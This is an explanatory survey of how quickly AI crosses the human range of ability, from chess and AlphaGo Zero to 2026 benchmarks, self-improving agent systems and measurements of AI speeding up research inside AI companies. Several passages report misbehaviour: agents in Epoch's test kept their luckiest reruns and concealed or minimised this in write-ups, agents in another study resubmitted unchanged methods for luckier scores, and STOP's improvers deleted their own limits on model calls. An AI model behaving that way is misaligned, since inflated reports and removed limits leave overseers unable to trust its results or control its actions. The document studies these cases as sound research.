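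The first program to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs was already close to the standard of eye specialists in 1996, but no program matched them until 2016. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, puts this step at around ten years, although the two dates are twenty years apart. On either count, the last small step up to professional level took longer than machines took to cross the whole human range in classifying photographs.

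Katja Grace, who leads much of this work, drew on an earlier set of records in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015). She argued that if AI usually crosses the human range slowly in single skills, a general AI will probably take some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. General ability is partly a collection of skills, so if each skill improves gradually and at a different time, general ability should not rise suddenly.

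Grace also gave a reason why general AI might be quicker. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points when their computing power doubles. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. At that rate, climbing from 800 to 2882 would take about seven doublings, or roughly ten years if computing power doubles every eighteen months. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, the climb would take 50 to 100 years through computing power alone. Chess programs took 49 years, with the help of better software. An AI that scaled as well as Grace's hypothetical brain would therefore cross the range about five times as fast as chess programs did, but it would still take years.

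### Why a small gap might take decades

Grace's figures changed Alexander's mind about the dates but left him wondering why machines should need decades to get from an ordinary person's ability to Einstein's if the two brains are almost the same. In 2017 he went through several possible answers.

One explanation, from Grace, is that differences in intelligence between people may come largely from harmful mutations, which appear in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. A small genetic difference could therefore correspond to a large engineering problem. Alexander liked the idea but thought it left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

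Another possibility is that people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. Alexander imagined a child whose powerful computer can run only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks, and it will be very slow. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similar way, performing close to the worst possible level, while masters have found a way to use more of their brains' power. But driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do, and self-driving cars had also been stuck for years between the worst human drivers and the best.

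He also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would keep its overall score in the human range for a long time. This is probably true of driving, but the idea doesn't explain why the average so often falls within the human range.

Alexander thought the data best fitted the explanation that the human range really is wide. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some universal scale, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot is still far above any animal, but most of the scale lies between him and Einstein. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 to reach Einstein at the same pace. As weak support, Alexander noted that the largest brain in a sample of 46 men was 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, a gap nearly as large as that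 between the smallest and a large chimpanzee's. He found the conclusion hard to believe. It was also worrying, because it would mean that evolution had multiplied intelligence many times over in a short period, and AI developers might be able to do the same once they had the right starting point.

A reader of Grace's 2015 post suggested a simpler explanation, that a chess beginner and a champion differ in training as well as intelligence, and that people may choose to compete at games like chess precisely because practice helps so much. The records would then show a wide range of trained skill, and Yudkowsky's drawing could still be right about untrained ability. This explains much of the 49 years, but less of the 12 years between a professional's rating and the best human's, because everyone in that part of the range, which is the part that matters for Kruel's question, has trained hard.

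### A few hours of self-play

In October 2017, DeepMind published results that seem to contradict all of this. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a new version of DeepMind's Go program that started with only the rules and used no human games. A neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who would win. A search program then used those estimates to explore what might happen after each move, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. The program played both sides of a game this way. Training then adjusted the network to bring its first guesses closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its predictions closer to the actual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, so the next games were better material to learn from.

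AlphaGo Zero improved only slightly with each round of training (Silver and Hassabis 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*), but it played 4.9 million games in three days. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

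AlphaZero, a more general version, did the same for three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it took less than two hours to pass the best shogi program, four to pass the chess program Stockfish and eight to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Stockfish was already far better than any person, so AlphaZero must have crossed the whole human range in chess in well under four hours.

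The Go experiment also supports the idea that human level is not a special threshold. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly past that of the best human players. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Self-play avoided the limit that imitation placed on the network's play, at least in a game where the rules decide who has won.

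However, AlphaGo Zero learned Go skills in a different order from human players. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human player learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned to read them surprisingly late. Even within one game, a machine can be ahead of experts in some respects while lacking something a novice knows.

### Two clocks

Decades and hours are both correct, because the first measures the progress of a whole field and the second measures a single training run. The field's time starts with the first program that plays like a beginner, and includes the years people spend inventing search methods, learning how to train networks and waiting for faster chips. The training run starts after all of that is finished. AlphaGo Zero's three days leave out everything DeepMind had learned from its earlier Go programs, as well as the decades of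 other people's work on which those programs depended.

Hours are also a poor measure of how much work a training run involves. AlphaZero played its practice games on 5,000 specialised chips. One of those chips would have taken more than two years to play the games AlphaZero needed to surpass Stockfish.

A third measure, between the two clocks, is the time one well-funded team took. DeepMind's Go program beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. By January 2017 a new version had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. In October 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero, after a longer training run of 40 days, a rating 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, a gap at which the weaker player should win about one game in 4,000. This progress took two years, well within Kruel's five years. Each version changed its own weights during training,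 but people designed each new version.

How quickly a professional-level AI would become vastly superhuman depends on whether the method that got it there can take it further without new ideas. AlphaGo Zero could keep improving just by training for longer, because a computer can score a finished game of Go almost instantly. If an AI could learn research in the same way, it might pass from professional to vastly superhuman in a single training run. But testing one idea about how to train a large model can take days or months, so an AI couldn't run millions of such tests in three days, as AlphaGo Zero did with games of Go.

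A single training run has so far taken a language model from random weights to something like human ability within months, mostly by predicting human text. Getting much further has usually required another model with better methods or more compute. Some LessWrong users therefore think the crossing is slow only for AI that learns from human text, and they still expect a different kind of AI to cross the range very quickly. Others point out that measured performance has risen fairly steadily as developers added compute, with no obvious break at human level. Both views are consistent with the past, but they lead to different forecasts for an AI that no longer depends on human examples.

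### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025, a user of the social network X wrote that the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism." He added that the interval was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

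LessWrong readers then argued about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One pointed out that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's, and that no recent evidence had changed that. Yudkowsky replied that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't been talking about the room above Einstein.

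This is a real concession on speed, since Yudkowsky had once defined a fast rise as one that takes weeks or hours. But he could fairly say that five years is short compared with the decades in AI Impacts' records. He had also won a bet with Christiano, who had thought it less likely than Yudkowsky did that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both had expected slower progress than there has been.

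### General systems since 2025

General systems have since risen through parts of the human range much faster than the single-purpose programs that played chess and Go. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of them correctly. Twenty-two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

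That model could use tools such as web search. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary of its results on *Humanity’s Last Exam*. A difference of that size explains only a small part of the rise. People are harder to place on the test. A good chemist could answer some of the chemistry questions and few of the others, so the exam has no equivalent of a beginner or a champion.

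The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Kruel meant by a professional. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay, and counts how often the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other recent models, so the professional's work is still better on most projects. A perfect score would mean only that AI matched or beat the professional every time, so the index can show AI reaching professional level but not how far it goes beyond.

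Mathematics has no such ceiling, because open problems can be arbitrarily hard. In July 2025, AI models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, where school students tackle problems that the organisers already know how to solve. Anthropic reported that by November 2026 Claude had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. This is a huge job, but mathematicians had found the proof itself in the 1990s.

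Anthropic also reported that the same model had solved two open problems in black hole physics.

In the sixteen months between the Olympiad medal and these results, AI went from problems that gifted teenagers can solve to work that professional researchers do. But formalising a known proof doesn't show that AI can find proofs that the best mathematicians can't, and two solved problems are too few to show that it is better than the best physicists.

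These gains make a crossing in under five years more plausible than the older records did. They add little support for a crossing in hours or days, since each gain took a year or more and several new models. They also make it harder to say when the crossing starts, because the model that formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem still did worse than professionals on most freelance projects.

None of these results shows that self-modification was the cause. Between tests, developers also bought more chips, improved their training methods, gave models more time to think and hired more researchers. Any of these changes would raise scores, as happened with AlphaGo. AI wrote much of the code and did part of the research, but benchmark scores don't show how much that contributed. Measuring AI's contribution requires comparing the pace of research with and without it, using evidence from inside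 the companies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast. That speedup would come from AI helping people build its successor, not from an agent rewriting its own code.

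## Experiments with AI that improves AI

Experiments can isolate the effect of self-improvement better than benchmark scores can, because researchers choose in advance which parts of itself a system may change and hold the rest constant.

"It improved itself" can mean that an AI improved once, improved repeatedly, or got better at improving. A typist who buys a better keyboard has improved once. If she then learns to touch-type and later memorises some shortcuts, she has improved repeatedly, but she is no better at finding ways to type faster. If she starts timing herself and can see which habits slow her down most, she has improved her ability to improve, and only this kind of improvement is recursive. To detect it in an AI, researchers can repeat the experiment with the original version making every change. If the original does as well as its improved descendants, repeated search explains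 the gains.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the strictest design for a self-improving machine. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the resources each operation uses and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also define the machine's goal, which is usually to maximize its expected total reward over the rest of its life.

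The proof searcher tries possible rewrites of the machine's code, each with an attempted proof. If it proves that making a rewrite now leads to more reward than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone would let the search continue, so the searcher must prove that this rewrite is better than waiting for another. In principle, such a machine could improve itself repeatedly and also get better at improving itself.

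The need for proof has kept the design theoretical. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. A Gödel machine must therefore pass over some changes that would help. Schmidhuber thought this shouldn't worry anyone, because people can't do much either when no proof exists. That seems wrong, since engineers routinely adopt unproved changes after testing them.

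The practical obstacle to proving that a change will help is bigger than the logical one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool sounds useful, but if it was designed for a different setup, it might confuse the agent. Whether it helps depends on how the model responds to it across all the tasks the agent might meet, and nobody knows how to prove that. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version of the Gödel machine wasn't possible until language-model agents arrived. The working systems test changes by experiment instead of proving that they help.

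Schmidhuber's theory also gives no timescale. His proof searcher has the best possible order of complexity, meaning its running time grows no faster than necessary as problems get larger. This measure ignores constant factors, which can be enormous.

### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

An early working system changed only its scaffold. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) describes a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is itself a program, the researchers could give it its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to an ordinary programming task.

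The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten ones and zeros. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its digits contains an odd number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The program has to work out the correct labels for new strings. Averaged over five runs, the improvers did better on unseen puzzles after one to three rounds of self-improvement. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, they got worse.

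Zelikman and colleagues then took a good improver from the fourth round and tried it on five other tasks. It beat the original on all of them. The score on a type of logic puzzle rose from 21% to 75%, but the score on a problem about assigning facilities to locations rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

STOP produced a better improver of programs, which is a narrow improvement in the ability to improve. But an improver that does better on ordinary tasks isn't necessarily better at rewriting itself, and individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next. The runs also had too few rounds to show whether the gains would have levelled off. Zelikman and colleagues say this was not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4's weights never changed. They had to protect the limits on how many times an improver could call GPT-4, because later versions deleted those limits when they were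 in the improver's own prompt.

Two years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine ran the process for much longer. It begins with one simple coding agent, a model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, so a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to better agents.

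The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were sensible but modest, such as viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

This experiment included the comparison that the typist example calls for. In one version, the original agent made all the changes and never benefited from them. It found improvements at first, but they soon tapered off, and the self-improving version went further on both tests. This is fairly good evidence that the self-improving agent's changes made it better at improving coding agents. It isn't evidence of acceleration, since the difficulty of finding further improvements may have grown faster than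 the agent's ability to find them.

The model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next stayed the same throughout. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the best scaffold, the score rose to 59.5%. The newer model scored only 19% in the original scaffold. The score therefore depended heavily on both the scaffold and the model, but the system could improve only the scaffold. It is unknown whether a longer run would have brought further improvement.

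An agent can edit its scaffold in minutes, which is fast enough even for the "hours" in Kruel's question, but the edit then has to be tested to see whether it helped. In this experiment, each new agent attempted at least ten programming tasks, and the most promising attempted 200. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes as a successor, therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its tools while working on a task instead of between rounds of testing.

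The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent rewrite its own code but keeps much of the procedure that produces the rewrites fixed. Hyperagents, from 2026, makes that procedure editable as well, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits Hyperagents with gains across several fields. A better procedure for making changes would be expected to help in more than one field, but so would better prompts and tools. Only comparing fixed and editable procedures can separate these explanations.

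### A model that writes its own lessons

A model can't read and edit its own weights as it can its scaffold. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model do it indirectly by writing its own training material. They compare this to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Their system, SEAL, has two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. A standard training algorithm then adjusts the weights using the passage and this list.
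2. In the outer loop, the researchers test the adjusted model on questions about the passage, without letting it see the text. They then train the original model to write more lists like the ones that led to the best answers.

The outer loop therefore trains the model to write notes that it can learn from. The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-weight model answered correctly after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

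| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After the outer loop, the model's notes were slightly more useful to it than notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But a good part of the gain came from having notes at all. With 200 passages, learning to write better notes added less than three percentage points.

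SEAL also learned to choose training settings for visual puzzles, where its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test was very small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had picked these puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the success rate was 100%.

In a sense, SEAL improved its ability to improve, because the outer loop made it better at learning from a text, but returns diminished after only two rounds. Repeated self-modification had worse results. When the model learned one passage after another, each update damaged some of what it had learned before, and its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that the permitted changes were narrow, since the model could choose its data and settings but a fixed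 procedure turned them into new weights.

### AlphaEvolve and the goals people give it

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves other programs instead of itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an imitation of natural selection. A language model modifies the better programs in a population, an evaluator scores the results, and the best are kept to be modified again. The user normally supplies the evaluator.

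AlphaEvolve's targets have included matrix multiplication, data-centre scheduling and circuit design, according to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). All of these affect the cost of training AI, so AlphaEvolve can contribute to its own successors if a company uses the results. That would be self-modification in the broad sense, but it would depend on the company's engineers and its next training run. AlphaEvolve improves a program repeatedly without getting better at improving programs, and, as with kernels, each gain often has a natural limit.

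This work still depends on people, who write the instructions, the starting program and the evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. An evaluator that leaves out an important condition will reward programs that violate it, and the experts often discovered the missing condition only after seeing results.

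### Rediscovering a method

All these systems worked on problems that people had already defined precisely. Researchers have also tested whether AI can start from a question and work out what to try.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new post-training method. Epoch judged their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

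Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after accounting for how much it slowed training, or 35% without that adjustment. Sol also seems to have copied its improvement from methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest, although their reasoning shows they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. An engineer who relied on the write-ups would have put useless methods into the next model, so someone has to check the work, which uses up some of the time the agents save.

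Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of it but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it, got several bad results and gave up. This suggests that the earlier agents might have failed to make the method work even if they had thought of it.

However, this was a single, hard test. The human method is known because it worked, and it came from a field where many researchers try many things. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched it either. The test is stronger evidence that these agents can't reliably produce a notable new method than that they are worse than a typical professional.

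### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents less guidance. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked it to write a paper on each that was good enough for a leading conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resembles its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to specialised chips. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then marked its work.

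The agents handled the engineering, and a person had to fix only one technical fault. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

But the authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, one scored 2 and the other 1. The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

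The agents also made poor use of good criticism. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than starting again or running a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers. But they can't tell how good the reviewers are, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.

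The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two questions can't represent a whole field. But a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had nearly all the same problems, so one badly designed scaffold probably doesn't explain them. The reviewers' complaints also don't look like a matter of taste. For example, one agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

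### Where the agents beat experienced researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got much better results from the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults in language models that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattering agreement with the user and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents could also see each other's results.

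The scores rose for all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of about six hours of work.

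The agents had large advantages in this comparison. They could revise their methods after seeing a score, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it. Revision was especially valuable because a method had to improve results on every one of three to five tests, or it scored zero overall. An agent could see which test had failed and fix the problem. For three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's general ability.

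The agents also had the advantage of more attempts. Their result was the best of about 150 methods, compared with about four human proposals for each fault, so luck raised the agents' figure more. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing what to measure and agents finding promising methods, rather than as a direct contest. The price difference makes that attractive, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, not counting the chips.

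In some runs, an agent started from a human idea, but this didn't improve its results. Agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't score better either. The agents seem to have succeeded mostly by refining the ideas they had.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to building a successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and the result approached the released model's scores on the ten faults. The post-training used only about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published methods use for this stage. But people had already done the pre-training and chosen the ten faults. Sonnet also improved the model only once, and nobody used the result to make the next improvement.

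### Choosing between research ideas

Someone still has to decide which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models make this kind of judgment by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart.

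Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, it would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so it isn't clear that even Fable 5 did better than chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both strong at other kinds of work, scored close to 50%.

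Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. On 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched the researchers 69% of the time, a result harder to attribute to chance. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each answered it.

The test measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong about which ideas will work. A model with better judgment would lose marks when it correctly disagreed with them. Carrying out the proposals and checking the results would be a fairer test but would take months and cost far more.

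### Why a score matters so much

These results make sense if the agents' main strength is the number of ideas they can try. Suppose each of an agent's ideas has a 2% chance of working. With 150 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one success. If a program can test which ideas work, even an agent with mostly bad ideas will usually get a good result. Without such a test, the agent has to choose by its own judgment, and if that is no better than chance, the idea it picks has only a 2% chance of working. This is roughly the difference between the agents that worked on measurable faults and the ones that wrote the rejected papers.

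Training adds to the effect, because reinforcement learning gives models the most practice at work that a program can check. The paper on TASTE describes both coming up with research ideas and evaluating them as hard to verify.

But a score isn't enough, since the agents in Epoch's test had one too and used it mainly to find lucky runs. A score guides a search only if small steps towards a good idea also raise it. A new training method may do worse than the old one until all its parts work together, which may be why Fable 5.1 gave up on a method that was known to succeed. Epoch's agents also had to beat a strong method with something new, whereas the agents that worked on measurable faults started from an untreated model, which many known methods would improve.

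The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, shows the same pattern. Its score is exact. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 attempts by 18 models on one version of the contest, some lasting eight days, and the agents exceeded the human baseline. But over the contest's history, people made the deeper discoveries. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way to adjust the weights, which cut the training time by 21%. AI systems have had more success with kernels. One system improved a kernel used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who had set that problem thought the system's strategy was similar to the best human one but better executed.

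How much this limits self-improvement depends on what kind of work drives AI research. If most progress comes from refining known methods against a score, today's agents can already do much of the work, and an AI could improve itself a lot without good judgment. If progress depends on occasional ideas like the Transformer, today's agents can't do the most important part. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how frontier AI development divides between these two kinds of work. It may also be possible to turn one kind into the other. People had to use their judgment to choose ten measurable faults and several tests for each, but agents could then do the rest.

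### From short experiments to long runs

None of these experiments measured r, the returns to research, which determines whether progress accelerates. To measure it, researchers would have to record how much work each successive improvement took over several doublings. Levelling off is also hard to interpret in a small experiment. SEAL may have stopped improving because there is a limit to how good a 7-billion-weight model's notes can be, and the Darwin Gödel Machine could never have passed 100% on its benchmark. A larger system might level off later or not at all.

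Results from small models can also mislead in the other direction. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from a speedrun would work in real training, and some innovations are useful only at large scale. Chen and colleagues checked their methods on models several times larger, but the leading models are far larger still.

A long run also gives errors time to build up. When SEAL made a series of updates, it lost some of what it had learned. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of runs, sometimes by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, as the agents did in Epoch's test. A monitor and a hidden test can catch this when people have designed both. If each AI built its successor on results that the previous one had inflated, reported progress could continue for some time after real progress had stopped.

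Published successes probably make AI look more capable than it is. *Expenditure horizon* (2026), a note by METR, warns that reports of AI contributions to research are biased towards the cases that worked. Published failures go out of date as models improve. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and plan to repeat their study with stronger models, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on Epoch's test than models from a year earlier would have.

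OpenRSI, a project building a benchmark for AI research agents, plans a pre-training task with about 18,000 chip-hours for each run, six times what Epoch gave its agents. By comparison, pre-training a leading model on 10,000 chips for a month, which is at the low end of current practice, takes about 7 million chip-hours.

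## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies practise self-improvement at full scale, because their researchers use each model to help build the next. But there is no control group, so anyone measuring the research speed-up has to estimate how a company such as Anthropic would be doing with the same chips, money and staff but without AI help.

To measure how much AI has accelerated progress inside AI companies, researchers first have to show that progress has become faster, on a scale that means the same thing in 2024 and 2026. Then they have to work out how much of the increase came from AI and how much from other factors, such as more compute, more staff, better data and luck.

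Revenue is a misleading measure of acceleration, because the combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if none of them grows faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

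### Counting code

AI companies often quote the share of their code that AI writes, which is above 80% at Anthropic, but this share doesn't measure how much AI has increased output. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 while AI writes 80, which leaves total output unchanged. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, output is five times as high, but AI's share is 80% in both cases.

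The total amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated the effect on research output using several standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. He assumed that each line of code was as good as before and no wordier. In all of the models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

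Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half thinking, and every finding required a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. If coding became instantaneous, they would have twice as much time to think, so they would produce twice as many findings and twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code doesn't fit that model. Researchers must be using more code for each finding, perhaps because it has become easier to produce. If code can partly replace other work, and the two matter equally, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8 times the output, or about 2.8.

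The extra code may also be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's note said that AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Similarly, Jack Clark's May 2026 survey of the evidence, *Automating AI Research*, documents people handing more work over to AI, which is good evidence of what AI can do but not of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

### Timing developers with and without AI

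In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. In a February 2026 update, it estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR still thought AI had probably made developers faster by late 2025, because the people and tasks that AI helped most tended to be missing from the experiment. Someone who relies on AI has little reason to volunteer for work without it. These gaps also mean the results are only weak evidence about the size of the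 gain.

Developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI helped them, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys. METR (2026) raised this problem in a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, which had relied partly on a staff survey. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

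Staff have since reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, they were actually about 8 times as productive, but there is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size.

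It also isn't clear what the employees were estimating. Someone might do 12 times as many tasks because AI made it worth doing tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier survey, asked Anthropic to define the quantity precisely and suggested "serial labor acceleration", which is how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to get the same benefit.

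### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

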